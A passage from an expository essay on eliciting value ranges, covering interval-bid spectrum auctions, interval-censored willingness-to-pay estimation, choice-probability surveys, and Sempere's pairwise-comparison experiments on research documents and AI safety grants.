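Letting bidders state ranges reduces efficiency very little. In the Canadian market, the gap between iMLCA and MLCA could easily be due to chance, while iMLCA's lead of two percentage points over the clock auction is statistically significant. The clock auction has an advantage in the small markets because bidders can choose which bundles to bid on. In the simpler of these markets, some bidders want fewer than 64 bundles and can report all of them.

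The convergence phase guarantees the best allocation only among bundles the auctioneer has asked about. iMLCA can therefore end with no possible loss under the perturbed valuation and still miss 3.8% of the value in the Canadian market, where the best allocation may include bundles the auctioneer never asked about.

In the Canadian market, iMLCA's revenue is about two fifths below MLCA's, although Lubin and colleagues describe it as slightly lower. The payments depend on the lower bounds for what the other bidders would have won, which iMLCA does little to tighten. The lower revenue matters less to a government that wants an efficient allocation than to a private seller.

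Most ranges stayed wide. Their average width was 55% of the upper bound after the initial questions and between 41% and 48% at the end. In the Canadian market, 37% of the final ranges were still wider than half their upper bound, and 19% were at most a tenth of it. The Canadian auctions took 122 rounds with the convergence phase and 496 with an older rule from ICE that makes bidders reduce the largest remaining errors in the prices. The older rule narrowed the ranges further, to an average of 33% of the upper bound.

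But width is an incomplete measure of effort. Bidders in the Canadian market each revised their ranges about 971 times after initially giving up to 500. MLCA asks for exact values but doesn't require bidders to revise them. If a revision means reopening a business plan, ranges could be more work overall. Lubin and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing an already small range may be harder than narrowing a wide one. Their measure doesn't account for this.

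### Whether bidders gain by misreporting

An auction is strategyproof if telling the truth is always a bidder's best strategy. iMLCA isn't strategyproof, and neither are MLCA and the clock auction. When bidders state ranges, a bidder can also manipulate the result by influencing how much the others tighten theirs. For example, Arden would like Brock's lower bound to stay low, because that reduces what Arden pays.

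Instead of a general guarantee, Lubin and colleagues prove that truthful ranges are an equilibrium under three assumptions. This means that no bidder can gain by misreporting if the others are truthful. The assumptions are that:

- a bidder can't affect the total value that the others report for the allocation without it;
- the lower bounds for the winning bundles equal their true values;
- the final allocation is efficient when everyone is truthful.

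The design supports the first assumption by including separate questions about allocations that leave out each bidder in turn. The tight final tolerance supports the second, and in the simulations the winning lower bounds totaled at most about 0.1% less than the true values. The third assumption usually held in the small markets but not in the Canadian one, so the equilibrium result doesn't cover the most realistic case. Without the third assumption, a bidder can still gain only by raising the total reported value of the final allocation, and a bidder that knows of a bundle that would do this can volunteer it.

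They also tested whether one bidder could gain by initially giving exact values, wider ranges, or ranges from zero to a huge number while the others kept to the usual method. None of these changed its profit significantly. For a national company in the Canadian market, average profit was between 2,345 and 2,388 million under all four strategies. But the standard errors were over 100 million, so a gain of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. All four strategies also kept the true value inside the range, so the test doesn't show whether bidders could gain by lying about their values.

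### What the design assumes about bidders

The simulated bidders always gave ranges that contained their true values, and narrowed them only as much as the rules required. Real bidders may not manage this, and many in Banerjee and Shogren's auctions did not. Suppose Brock guesses that the licence is worth £50 million to £65 million, when a proper study would have shown £95 million. Arden's lower bound of £70 million is above that whole range, so the auctioneer has no reason to ask Brock again, and Arden wins even if its own value is only £90 million.

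The model also assumes that each company's value is independent of what the others know. Parkes notes that spectrum values partly depend on things that affect every bidder, such as population and technology. If the licence has a partly common value, a rival's bids could give Brock good reason to move its range, not just narrow it.

Some bidders may not be able to narrow their ranges at all. *Knightian Auctions* (2011) questions whether anyone can be sure that a good is worth exactly $17,975 to them rather than $18,001. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) studies bidders who are uncertain about their own values and have incomplete preferences. Suppose such a bidder can say only that a licence is worth £50 million to £80 million to her, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding £75 million instead of £55 million matters only if the highest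 rival bid is between the two. If that bid is £65 million, winning could leave her up to £15 million better or worse off, so she has no clear reason to choose either bid. An activity rule would force her to choose anyway, as a sharper question does to someone with an imprecise preference.

Another way to avoid exact values is to announce prices and ask each bidder which bundle it wants. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) describes an auction that uses only such questions. The answers give bounds, because a company that asks for a bundle at £40 million must value it at £40 million or more. But Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions these questions can't secure much more than half the possible value, however many the auctioneer asks. Their own design starts with 40 questions about prices and then asks for up to 60 exact values. In their simulations of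 the Canadian market, it lost 4.8% of the possible value, compared with 7.5% for the clock auction. Their design reduces the number of exact values bidders must work out, whereas iMLCA lets bidders leave most values rough. Simulations can't show which design real bidders would find easier, and Lubin and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments to study how bidders perceive iMLCA compared with other designs.

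## Estimating how values are spread in a population

An auctioneer can keep asking bidders to tighten their ranges, but most surveys ask each person only once. Survey researchers also have a different goal, which is to learn how values are distributed across a population. For example, a government deciding whether to clean up a river needs to know the average willingness to pay, from which it can calculate the total benefit, and the share of people who would pay a particular fee.

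### What the ranges show without further assumptions

Suppose three people value a cleaner river at £10 to £50, £20 to £30 and £0 to £100, and each person's exact value lies somewhere in their range. The average is lowest if all three values are at the bottom of their ranges and highest if all three are at the top, so it lies between £10 and £60. The median, or middle value, lies between the median of the lower ends (£10) and the median of the upper ends (£50).

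In *Quantile Regression with Interval Data*, Beresteanu and Sasaki (2017) prove that the same reasoning works for any quantile, such as the value that a quarter of people fall below. They also prove that the bounds can't be tighter, because every figure between them could be the true one. For example, the median is £35 if the first and third people's values are £35 and the second's is £30.

An analyst who uses midpoints gets £30, £25 and £50, which average £35. The extra precision comes from the analyst's assumption about where each value lies. Economists have long known that regressions on midpoints can be badly biased, as Beresteanu and Sasaki note.

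Surveying more people doesn't remove the bounds. If three million people gave these three answers in equal numbers, the average could still be anywhere from £10 to £60. A larger sample shows more accurately which ranges people give, but not where their values lie within them, so the average is only partially identified. The share of people who would pay a £40 fee could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, because the second person wouldn't pay it and either of the others might.

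The median can have an upper bound even when the average has none. If the third person had said "£0 or more", the average would have no upper bound, but the median still couldn't be above £50.

### Turnbull's estimator

To get a narrower result, analysts often use an estimator that the statistician Bruce Turnbull published in 1976 for interval-censored data, where each observation is only known to lie within some interval. It works like this:

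1. Cut the money scale at every endpoint that anyone gave. The three answers above produce the cells £0–10, £10–20, £20–30, £30–50 and £50–100.
2. Guess what share of people have values in each cell, such as a fifth in each.
3. Divide each person among the cells in her range, in proportion to the current shares.
4. Average over all the people to get new shares.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the shares stop changing.

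The final shares are the ones that make the stated ranges most probable. In the example, the share in the £20–30 cell rises from 20% to 51% after one round and 70% after two, then approaches 100%, so the estimator puts everyone in the only cell that all three ranges contain. The average must then be between £20 and £30, although the ranges allowed anything from £10 to £60.

This makes sense for some medical data. If a patient was healthy at a check-up in March and ill at one in June, the illness began in between. As long as check-up dates are unrelated to when people fall ill, the overlap between patients' intervals is good evidence of when illnesses tend to begin.

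For willingness to pay, the equivalent assumption is that someone whose value is £12 is just as likely to say "£10 to £50" as someone whose value is £48. Ekström (2010) points out in *Nonparametric estimation for classic and interval open-ended data in contingent valuation* that this isn't reasonable when people choose their own ranges. One person might start from a sum she is comfortable with and add a large margin above it, while another might start from the most she could afford and work down.

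### When the choice of range depends on the value

Statisticians call censoring informative when the range a person gives depends on where her value lies within it. Suppose half the population says £0 to £20 and the other half says £10 to £30. Turnbull's estimator puts everyone's value between £10 and £20. But if people's values are always near the top of their ranges, half the values are almost £20 and half almost £30, so the true average is nearly £25. If their values are always near the bottom, the true average is just over £5. Turnbull's estimator gives the same result in both cases, however many people answer.

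Ekström found errors of this kind in simulated surveys of 200 people. The standard estimate of willingness to pay was too low when values tended to be near the top of the ranges, and too high when they tended to be near the bottom.

A survey of anglers on the Torne river, which runs between Sweden and Finland, accidentally gave Ekström a possible remedy. The form asked for either an exact sum or a range, but many anglers gave both. Their answers show where exact values tend to lie within ranges, and an analyst can apply this pattern to people who gave only a range. In his simulations, where 20% of people gave both answers, the corrected estimates were close to the true distribution.

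The simplest form of the correction assumes that values' relative positions are distributed the same way within every range, whether it runs from £10 to £20 or from £0 to £500. Ekström also offers a version in which this distribution can vary with the range's relative width. Both versions require people who give a range and an exact sum to resemble those who give only a range. This was true in the simulations, but real people who can name an exact sum may well choose their ranges differently from those who can't.

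### Asking a second question

Belyaev and Kriström (2010) extended Turnbull's estimator to ranges that people choose themselves. Using this extension requires knowing how likely people with different values are to state each range, which researchers can't infer from the ranges alone. Belyaev and Kriström (2012) therefore proposed a two-step survey. People first state ranges freely, and researchers then use the endpoints to construct brackets for a second question. This way, researchers don't have to invent the brackets or make further assumptions about how people's ranges relate to their values.

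The researchers also need to know when they have collected enough ranges in the first step. In *Analysis of survey data containing rounded censoring intervals* (2015), the stopping rule depends on the coverage probability, which is roughly the chance that the next person will give a range that someone has already given.

*Quantile regression with interval-censored data in questionnaire-based studies* (Angelov, Ekström and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a pilot survey that is used only to collect endpoints. In the main survey, new respondents each state a range and then say which part of it contains their value. The researchers can split the range at one or two randomly chosen endpoints from the pilot, or they can split it at the pilot endpoint nearest the middle and then split the part the person chooses in the same way.

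Suppose 100 people say £0 to £20 and another 100 say £10 to £30, and the researchers split every range in the middle:

| Stated range | Choose the lower half | Choose the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| £0 to £20 | 20 people | 80 people |
| £10 to £30 | 20 people | 80 people |

These add up to 10% of people between £0 and £10, 50% between £10 and £20, and 40% between £20 and £30. Turnbull's estimator would have put nobody in the top group. Without assumptions, the first answers limited the average only to between £5 and £25. The second answers narrow this to between £13 and £23, and the range remains because we don't know where values lie within each £10 cell. To estimate a median exactly, Angelov and colleagues draw a smooth curve through the known shares at the endpoints, which is a further assumption.

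They don't have to assume that values tend to be in any particular part of people's ranges, since the follow-up measures this. But they do assume that:

- each person has an exact value, and it is inside her stated range;
- she chooses the part that contains it, wherever the researchers split the range;
- whether she answers the follow-up doesn't depend on her value;
- people round their endpoints, so that the number of different ranges stays limited as the sample grows.

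As with any question that asks for more precision, someone with an imprecise preference may pick a part of the range anyway, and the analyst would treat her answer as a fact about her value.

Angelov and Ekström had worked out how to estimate the shares within each range in earlier work. The 2022 method uses these shares to compare groups of people. In one set of simulations, there were three groups, which differed both in their values and in how they chose their ranges. The table compares the new method with one that assumes ranges are independent of values, using average estimates from surveys of 1,500 people:

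| Group | People whose value is nearer the top of their range | True median | Estimate assuming independence | Estimate from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 62 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 70% | 74 | 71.8 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 86 | 85.9 | 86.1 |

Assuming independence makes the groups look more different than they are, because it counts part of the difference in how they chose ranges as a difference in values. The bias was about as large with 1,500 people as with 100. But in simulations with 100 people and two personal characteristics instead of one, the new method's estimates were usually further from the truth than the standard ones, because it had to estimate many shares from few answers.

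Angelov and colleagues also used the method with 178 people in the Philippines, who gave ranges for the prices of rice and two kinds of fish. The follow-up question asked which half of the range was more likely to contain the price. This is easier to answer than which half contains it, but it doesn't quite match the method's assumptions, since the price will sometimes be in the less likely half.

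### One survey and its many averages

In *Estimation of WTP with point and self-selected interval responses*, Ranneby and Yu analysed a web survey about improving the river in Bollnäs, a Swedish municipality. Of the 135 respondents, 47 gave a range, 36 gave an exact sum, and 52 said they would pay nothing, so ranges made up 35% of all answers and 57% of those above zero. The exact sums averaged 482 kronor, and the midpoints of the ranges averaged 495.

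Ranneby and Yu first assumed that each range contained an exact, unobserved value. They estimated average willingness to pay twice, once with a method that uses the same likelihood as Turnbull's and once by assuming a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters. They then treated each range as the respondent's own uncertainty, represented by a probability distribution over the sums in it. This distribution was either uniform, with every sum equally likely, or triangular, with the probability falling in a straight line on either side of a peak.

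The table shows how the average depends on these choices. The rows for the lower and upper ends give the bounds without assumptions, which follow from Ranneby and Yu's other figures.

| Treatment of the ranges | Average among people who would pay something | Average including zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is at the lower end | 331 | 203 |
| Hidden value, Weibull distribution | 421 | 259 |
| Own uncertainty, lower end most likely | 437 | 268 |
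| Hidden value, Turnbull's likelihood | 465 | 286 |
| Own uncertainty, uniform or middle most likely | 490 | 301 |
| Own uncertainty, upper end most likely | 543 | 334 |
| Everyone is at the upper end | 649 | 399 |

Ranneby and Yu's estimates including zeros run from 259 to 334 kronor, so the highest is 29% above the lowest. They conclude that the Weibull estimate is too low, since it is even lower than the estimate that treats the bottom of every range as the most likely value. This is a good reason to distrust the Weibull curve. They also think the estimate from Turnbull's likelihood tends to be too low, partly because it is below the average of the exact sums. That argument is weaker, because people who gave ranges may have had lower values. The survey had no follow-up question to show where their values were.

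The bounds without assumptions are 196 kronor apart. The standard error of the average, which measures the uncertainty from having only 135 respondents, is about 41 kronor in the version where the middle of the range is most likely. It should probably be nearer 47, because Ranneby and Yu treat the share of zeros as if they knew it exactly. With ten times as many respondents, the standard error would fall to about 15 kronor, but the bounds would stay about as far apart.

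### Uncertainty within each person

When a range describes a person's own uncertainty, the survey contains two kinds of variation. People differ from each other, and each person is also unsure of her own value. If every sum in a range is equally likely, Ranneby and Yu's formula for the variance of the average is

S²/n + (1/n²) × the sum of (U − L)²/12 over everyone who gave a range,

where n is the number of people, S² is the variance between people, and L and U are the ends of a person's range. For people who would pay something, the added term raises the standard error only from 66 to 70 kronor. This is because Ranneby and Yu assume that people's uncertainties are independent and so mostly cancel out. A mistake about where values tend to lie within ranges doesn't cancel out. Moving the most likely point from the bottom of every range to the top raises the average by 106 kronor.

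Some surveys collect more detail about each person's uncertainty. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Modeling Multiple Bounded Uncertainty Choice Data*, Evans, Flores and Boyle (2002) worked with a format in which people see a list of sums and answer "definitely yes", "probably yes", "not sure", "probably no" or "definitely no" to each. Earlier analysts had converted these answers to yes or no. Suppose someone says "definitely yes" to £10, "probably yes" to £20, "probably no" to £50 and "definitely no" to £100. Her value is between £10 and £20 if only "definitely yes" counts as yes, but between £20 and £50 if "probably yes" counts too.

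Evans and colleagues instead read the answers as probabilities that her value is above each sum. They drew on psychologists' studies of similar words to set "probably yes" at 75% and "probably no" at 15%, with "definitely yes" at 100%. If "definitely no" means 0%, her average value is between £22 and £50. This avoids an arbitrary choice between yes and no, but the result depends on the percentages. They acknowledge that people use such words differently.

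A study of car buying by the economist Thomas Juster provides some evidence that probabilities are worth collecting. People's stated chances of buying a car were related to whether they bought one. Once he took these chances into account, knowing whether people said they intended to buy a car did not improve the predictions.

### What choice probabilities can identify

Researchers can also ask people directly for the percentage chance that they would choose one option over another, as in the surveys that Méango and Girsberger (2025) study in *Just Ask Them Twice*. Like the range method that Wang and colleagues tested with chocolate, this lets people say when they are unsure about a price. Previous researchers had estimated each person's values separately, which took up to 16, 22 or 42 questions per person. Méango and Girsberger show that one or two questions per person can be enough to estimate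 how values are distributed in the population.

Suppose a student is choosing between a public-sector and a private-sector job that both pay 500,000 francs a month. Her return to the private job is the rise in the public wage that would make her indifferent between the two. She doesn't know this figure yet, because the scenario leaves out things she would learn before deciding, such as how pleasant each workplace is. But if her return turned out to be less than 100,000 francs, she would take the public job once it paid 600,000. So the chance she gives of choosing the public job at 600,000 is also the chance that her return is less than 100,000. In symbols,

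F(s) = 1 − m(y + s),

where F(s) is the probability that her return is at most s, y is the public wage, and m(y + s) is her chance of choosing the private job if the public one paid s more.

Each student needs to answer only one such question if the researchers assign the wages at random, because students who see a public wage of 600,000 are then similar to those who see 500,000. If 40% of the students who see 600,000 say they are at least 50% likely to choose the public job, then 40% of all students have a median return of 100,000 francs or less. The researchers can use percentages other than 50% to find out how unsure students are, as well as how much they differ.

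To learn how much students would pay for a feature of a job, such as security, the researchers need two answers from each student, one for a job with the feature and one for a job without it. Suppose half the students have a return of zero and half have a return of 100,000 francs, whether or not the private job is secure. Without both answers from each student, the researchers can't tell whether nobody cares about security or whether half the students would pay 100,000 francs for it and the other half would pay 100,000 francs to avoid it.

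The result depends on several conditions. The scenarios must be unrelated to people's characteristics, which random assignment ensures. Raising the income in one option must always make the other less attractive. The incomes in the survey must cover the values of interest. For example, if the public wage never goes above 600,000 francs, researchers can't estimate from the survey how many students would need 700,000. People must also state their true chances. If inattention or misunderstanding distorts the answers, Méango and Girsberger suggest asking twice and using statistical methods that allow for measurement error.

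Méango and Girsberger applied the method to interviews with 587 students at two elite institutions in Côte d'Ivoire. Each student saw five pairs of jobs and gave the probability of choosing each sector. The answers tended to be multiples of 10%, but few were suspiciously extreme and there was no unusual cluster at 50%. At equal wages, the median return to choosing one sector over the other ranged from a gain of 60% of the average perceived public wage at the top decile to a loss of 69% at the bottom decile. Individual students were also very unsure of their returns. Because the sample was small for so many job features, Méango and Girsberger used a partly parametric estimator, so the estimates require more assumptions than the theorem.

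The method also assumes that each student will know her return by the time she chooses. That is plausible if she says 50% because she hasn't yet seen the workplaces. But if she says it because she has no exact rate for trading security for pay, she may still be unsure after seeing them, and the analyst would mistake an imprecise preference for missing information about the jobs.

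## Experiments on comparing the worth of research and grants

Méango and Girsberger asked many students a few questions each. In each of two experiments, Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute instead asked six people to make many comparisons. They compared research documents and charitable grants, which have no market price and no obvious unit of value.

### From pairs to one scale

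Sempere built a web application called the Utility Function Extractor, which he introduced in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021). The user sees two items and enters how many times as valuable one is as the other, as a single number such as 50 or 0.01. The user decides what "valuable" means.

The application chooses the pairs using merge sort, which splits the list of items in half, sorts each half, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the next item from each. Fifteen items form 105 pairs, but merge sort never needs more than 45 comparisons. It also skips any pair whose order is already determined by earlier answers, so nobody can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

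The sizes of the answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose a user says that A is worth 3 times as much as B, B is worth 4 times as much as C, and A is worth 5 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times as much as C, so no values for A, B and C fit all three answers. She could fix this by changing any one answer, making A worth 12 times C, B worth about 1.7 times C, or A worth 1.25 times B.

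If she changes nothing, the application averages her inconsistent comparisons. It gives one item a value of 1 and looks for chains of comparisons linking each other item to it, going only up or only down the ranking. It multiplies the ratios along each chain, then takes the geometric mean of these products as the item's value. With C as the reference, A has a direct chain worth 5 and a chain through B worth 12, so its value is √(5 × 12), or about 7.7. B has only its direct chain, so its value is 4.

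The choice of reference changes the result. The table rescales each version so that C is worth 1:

| Method | A | B | C | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, with C as reference | 7.7 | 4.0 | 1 | 1.9 times |
| Chains, with A as reference | 7.7 | 2.6 | 1 | 3.0 times |
| Chains, with B as reference | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 3.0 times |
| Regression on logarithms | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.2 times |

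With B as the reference, the application ignores the direct comparison of A with C, because no chain to B can use it without changing direction. The last row uses the method from *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, by the statistician Jonas Moss (2022). It takes logarithms to turn ratios into differences, then finds the values that fit all the differences with the smallest total squared error. This spreads the contradiction evenly, changing each of the three answers by a factor of 1.34, and gives the same ratios whichever item is worth 1.

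If the user had compared everything with C, she would have said 5 for A and 4 for B, and the inconsistency with her view that A is worth 3 times as much as B would have stayed hidden. Sempere asks about pairs mainly to reveal such inconsistencies. In a similar example, he treats the inconsistency as a range, which here would put A at 5 to 12 times C. That isn't a range judgement, because the user never gave a lower or an upper bound.

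### Six researchers and fifteen documents

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere reports on six people who each used the application for one to two hours. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The fifteen documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory.

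The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how far apart they were in value. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so his top document was worth about 126,000 times as much as his bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average was 7.6. The researchers gave each ratio as a single number instead of a range, so these spans show how far apart they placed their best and worst documents, not how unsure they were about any document.

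Multiplying several factors can easily produce a very large difference in estimated worth. One commenter defended a difference of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence* by saying that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. If each of those factors were ten times too high, the product would be a thousand times too high.

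Individuals also contradicted themselves. One chain of Misha Yagudin's answers implied that a document was worth 400 times (2 × 100 × 2) as much as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Leech tried hard to be consistent, and Sempere describes him as generally consistent, but his comparisons implied that two documents differed in value by a factor of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

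Moss measured this inconsistency with his regression. For five of the six people, a typical answer differed from the fitted value by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech the factor was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 when Moss left out four of Leech's answers. Removing the worst answers would improve anyone's score, but such a large drop suggests that Leech gave a few wild answers rather than being careless throughout.

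Moss advises people not to aim for consistency. Someone who calculates her next answer from her earlier ones gives the analyst no new information, and her result depends on which questions came first. This advice is the opposite of showing people consistency bounds before each question, and it suits only methods that average out errors.

Moss was impressed by how well the six people agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70. Scores for pairs ranged from 0.40 (Moorhouse and Leech) to 0.91 (Leech and Yagudin). These scores are compatible with Sempere's more pessimistic account because Moss measured agreement between logarithms. When documents differ by factors of millions, two people can disagree tenfold about one of them and still have a high agreement score.

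The fitted values were also very uncertain. Using Leech's answers alone, Moss's 95% confidence interval for the value of Shannon's paper was 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference document. Combining all six participants' answers narrowed this only to between 44 and 10,740 times. Combining them also makes sense only if the participants were estimating the same thing, which they may not have been. Some were unsure whether "value" meant everything a document had achieved or only its counterfactual value, meaning what it added beyond what would have happened anyway. The counterfactual value of Shannon's paper depends on how soon someone else would have invented information theory. Linch Zhang, one of the six, commented that he had very little intuition about the counterfactual value of research unless he had thought about it deeply.

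### Ranges for nine grants

Sempere then changed the application to accept ranges. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), he asked six people, four of whom had taken part in the first experiment, to compare the value of nine grants from a large American funder. One grant gave the University of Oxford $429,770 for research on the global politics of AI. If a participant answered "1 to 10", the software converted this to a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a 90% chance that the ratio of the two grants' values was between 1 and 10.

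Participants made their first estimates in two ways:

1. They compared pairs of grants in the Utility Function Extractor.
2. They filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and each reference grant with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Participants then saw both sets of results and gave a best guess. About a month after the first estimates, most of them discussed the grants for an hour, and participants revised their figures by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants. The process took each person about two to three hours.

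Sempere was very surprised to find that one person's two intervals for the same grant often didn't overlap. Five people had used both methods, which gives 25 pairs of intervals for five of the grants. Nine of those pairs (36%) didn't overlap, and two people accounted for eight of the nine. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance of a pair not overlapping would be at most 20%, because at least one interval in such a pair must be wrong. But the nine cases aren't independent, because one odd comparison can shift several of a person's estimates at once.

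Ranges could also clash within a single method. Sempere published the answers that one participant gave in the application:

| Comparison | Stated range |
|---|---|
| A fellowship programme compared with the research group AI Impacts | 10 to 20 times as valuable |
| The Oxford grant compared with the fellowship programme | 20 to 50 times as valuable |
| The Oxford grant compared with AI Impacts | 20 to 100 times as valuable |

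The first two answers imply that the Oxford grant was worth 200 to 1,000 times as much as AI Impacts, and that entire range is above the third answer. Giving ranges didn't prevent the three-item problem from recurring. If an analyst treated the bounds as constraints, no set of values would satisfy all of them.

After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. For the first grant on the list, the narrowest of their six intervals ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, and all six included the values from 48 to 54. Overlap is a lenient test of agreement, though, since an interval from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. The participants might have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. They also had a new way of answering, which some found easier than comparing pairs, and this may explain some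 of the agreement.

One of the six intervals went down to −16, because some participants thought a grant might have done harm. Negative values are hard to handle with ratios, because a lognormal range can't include zero and a geometric mean doesn't work when some estimates are positive and others negative. Sempere's *Utility Tools*, the software package for combining the answers, can average whole distributions instead of their means, but he found this slow and still difficult.

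### What the ranges were about

Commenters objected that it was unclear which uncertainties the distributions were supposed to cover. Suppose a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that a line of research is misguided and worth nothing, and a 20% chance that it is worth 100 units. She could express this belief either as the research's expected value, which is exactly 20, or as a 90% interval of 0 to 100 for how much it might turn out to be worth.

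Sempere thought many of the participants' intervals were too narrow, often covering only a factor of ten. He suggested ambiguous instructions as one explanation, because he couldn't remember telling participants whether to estimate value or expected value. This ambiguity could also explain some of the differences between participants, so an analyst can't tell from the widths who was more unsure.

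One commenter would have preferred single estimates of expected value, which are easier to give and to interpret. Sempere replied that distributions can reveal disagreements that single numbers hide, and can help show whether more research would be worthwhile. Moss also doubts that asking for distributions is worth the trouble, because an analyst can infer someone's uncertainty from how inconsistent her comparisons are. But inconsistency isn't quite the same as uncertainty. Someone who values every paper by its number of readers will be perfectly consistent, even if she has little idea whether readership matters.

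### How much six people can show

Sempere chose participants he knew and whose judgement he trusted. Some of their answers contradicted each other by factors of ten or more, which is more striking because the participants were used to thinking about such questions.

All six people in the first experiment contradicted themselves to some extent, but six are too few to show how common such contradictions are. Even if Sempere had drawn them at random, he could have been 95% confident only that at least 61% of people would do the same. He suspects that the people who distribute charitable funds are just as inconsistent, but he didn't test them.

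The experiments also cannot show which method is more accurate, because nobody knows the true value of the documents or grants. Sempere suggests having a separate group make its own estimates, which would at least show whether the agreement came from that particular discussion. He thinks quick comparisons may help find disagreements or make a first evaluation. For important decisions, he recommends modelling the steps through which a grant would have its effect.

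The contradictions also don't show whether the participants had exact ratios in mind. They spent only a few minutes on each item, so they might have been more consistent with more time.

### Storing a range for every pair

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has also proposed recording such estimates as relative value functions. An analyst stores a range for the ratio between the values of each pair of items, instead of one range per item in a common unit.

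Suppose a charity ran the same workshop twice, with 20 students the first time and 30 the second. Nobody knows how much good it does to train one student, but it might be worth anywhere from 0.01 to 10 years of healthy life. The first workshop is then worth 0.2 to 200 years and the second 0.3 to 300. From these two ranges alone, the second workshop could be worth anywhere from 0.0015 to 1,500 times as much as the first. If an analyst treats each range as a separate lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability inside the bounds, the second workshop has only a 55% chance of being better.

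But most of the uncertainty is about the value of training a student, which affects both workshops in the same way:

| Value of training one student in the first workshop | First workshop | Second workshop, if its students gained as much | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 years | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |

If the students in the second workshop might have gained up to 20% more or less than those in the first, the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.8. The second workshop is therefore certainly better, even though the value of each is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 or more. Separate ranges lose this information because they don't record which values go together, as with the trips to Australia and South Africa.

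The analyst writes a short program to calculate the ranges, so nobody has to enter each one by hand. The program defines the value of training a student in one place and uses it for both workshops. When someone asks about a pair of items, the program draws possible values for everything the two depend on, divides one item's value by the other's in each draw, and reports the resulting range. A single list in years of healthy life would work equally well if it kept the values from each draw together, but published lists rarely do.

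The format is most useful for comparing similar options, which funders often have to do. Two people who disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war may still agree about which of two climate projects is better. The analyst can add a common unit as one more item when someone needs it. However, people have to write and check code, and a single ratio still fails when an item's value might be zero or negative. The program then has to return both items' values from each draw instead of dividing them.

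The program calculates every ratio from the same draws, so its answers can't contradict each other as the participant's answers about the Oxford grant did. But someone still has to choose the numbers that go into it. If the programmer enters that participant's first two ranges, the program will value the Oxford grant at hundreds of times as much as AI Impacts, and its output won't show that he said "20 to 100" when asked directly.

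## When people share one value and when they hold different ones

To combine the six researchers' answers, Moss had to assume that they were all estimating the same thing. If they weren't, he averaged out real differences in what they valued. Anyone who collects ranges from several people has to choose whether to treat them as estimates of one shared value or as reports of different values, and that choice can change which option ranks first.

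### Three residents, one question

Suppose the council asks three residents how much health matters relative to amenity. The clinic is better if health matters more than 1.5 times as much as amenity, and the sports park is better if it matters less than that.

| Resident | Stated range | Better plan within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Joan | 1 to 1.4 | Sports park |
| Keith | 1.2 to 2 | Either |
| Lena | 1.6 to 3 | Clinic |

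If the council asked residents to estimate the average ratio among everyone in the town, they were all estimating one shared value. Joan's range ends at 1.4 and Lena's starts at 1.6, so at least one of them is wrong. If the council instead asked how much health matters to each resident personally, their values may be heterogeneous, and the ranges in the table don't contradict each other. A vague question, such as "How important is health compared with amenity?", could be read either way.

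| Assumption | What the council does | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Drops Lena's range and intersects the others | 1.2 to 1.4 | Sports park |
| Shared value | Drops Joan's range and intersects the others | 1.6 to 2 | Clinic |
| Shared value | Averages the endpoints | 1.27 to 2.13 | Open |
| Different values | Counts supporters of the clinic | One third to two thirds | Depends on Keith |

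Intersecting the ranges is the right method if there is one exact ratio and every range contains it. Here the three ranges have no ratio in common, so the council must drop one of them. Dropping either Joan's or Lena's would satisfy the rule of removing as few ranges as possible, so the council can't use that rule to choose between them.

Averaging always produces a range, but it may not be a sensible one. The average here includes 1.5, which both Joan and Lena rule out. Giving some people more weight rarely settles the choice either. The average is entirely above 1.5 only if Lena gets at least three quarters of the weight, and entirely below it only if Joan gets at least five sixths.

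### When another person's range should change yours

Economists distinguish between common and private values. An oil field has a common value, because it holds the same amount of oil whichever company drills it. If one company estimates that the field is worth £16 million to £30 million and then learns that a competent rival put it at £10 million to £14 million, it should lower its own estimate. It should be especially careful if it wins an auction for the field, because the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated most, a problem known as the winner's curse.

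A painting that someone wants to hang at home has a private value, so the buyer has no reason to like it less if a neighbour would pay less for it. Many goods, like the radio licences in the auctions with interval bids, have a value that is partly private and partly shared.

The residents' ratios could be in between too, because they depend partly on what the step from the worst to the best health score achieves. Suppose Joan thinks this step means getting to a doctor 10 minutes sooner, Lena thinks 20 minutes, and Keith thinks 15. The council then tells them that the correct figure is 15. If the value of the step is proportional to the minutes saved, Joan should multiply her range by 1.5 and Lena should multiply hers by 0.75:

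| Resident | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|
| Joan | 1 to 1.4 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
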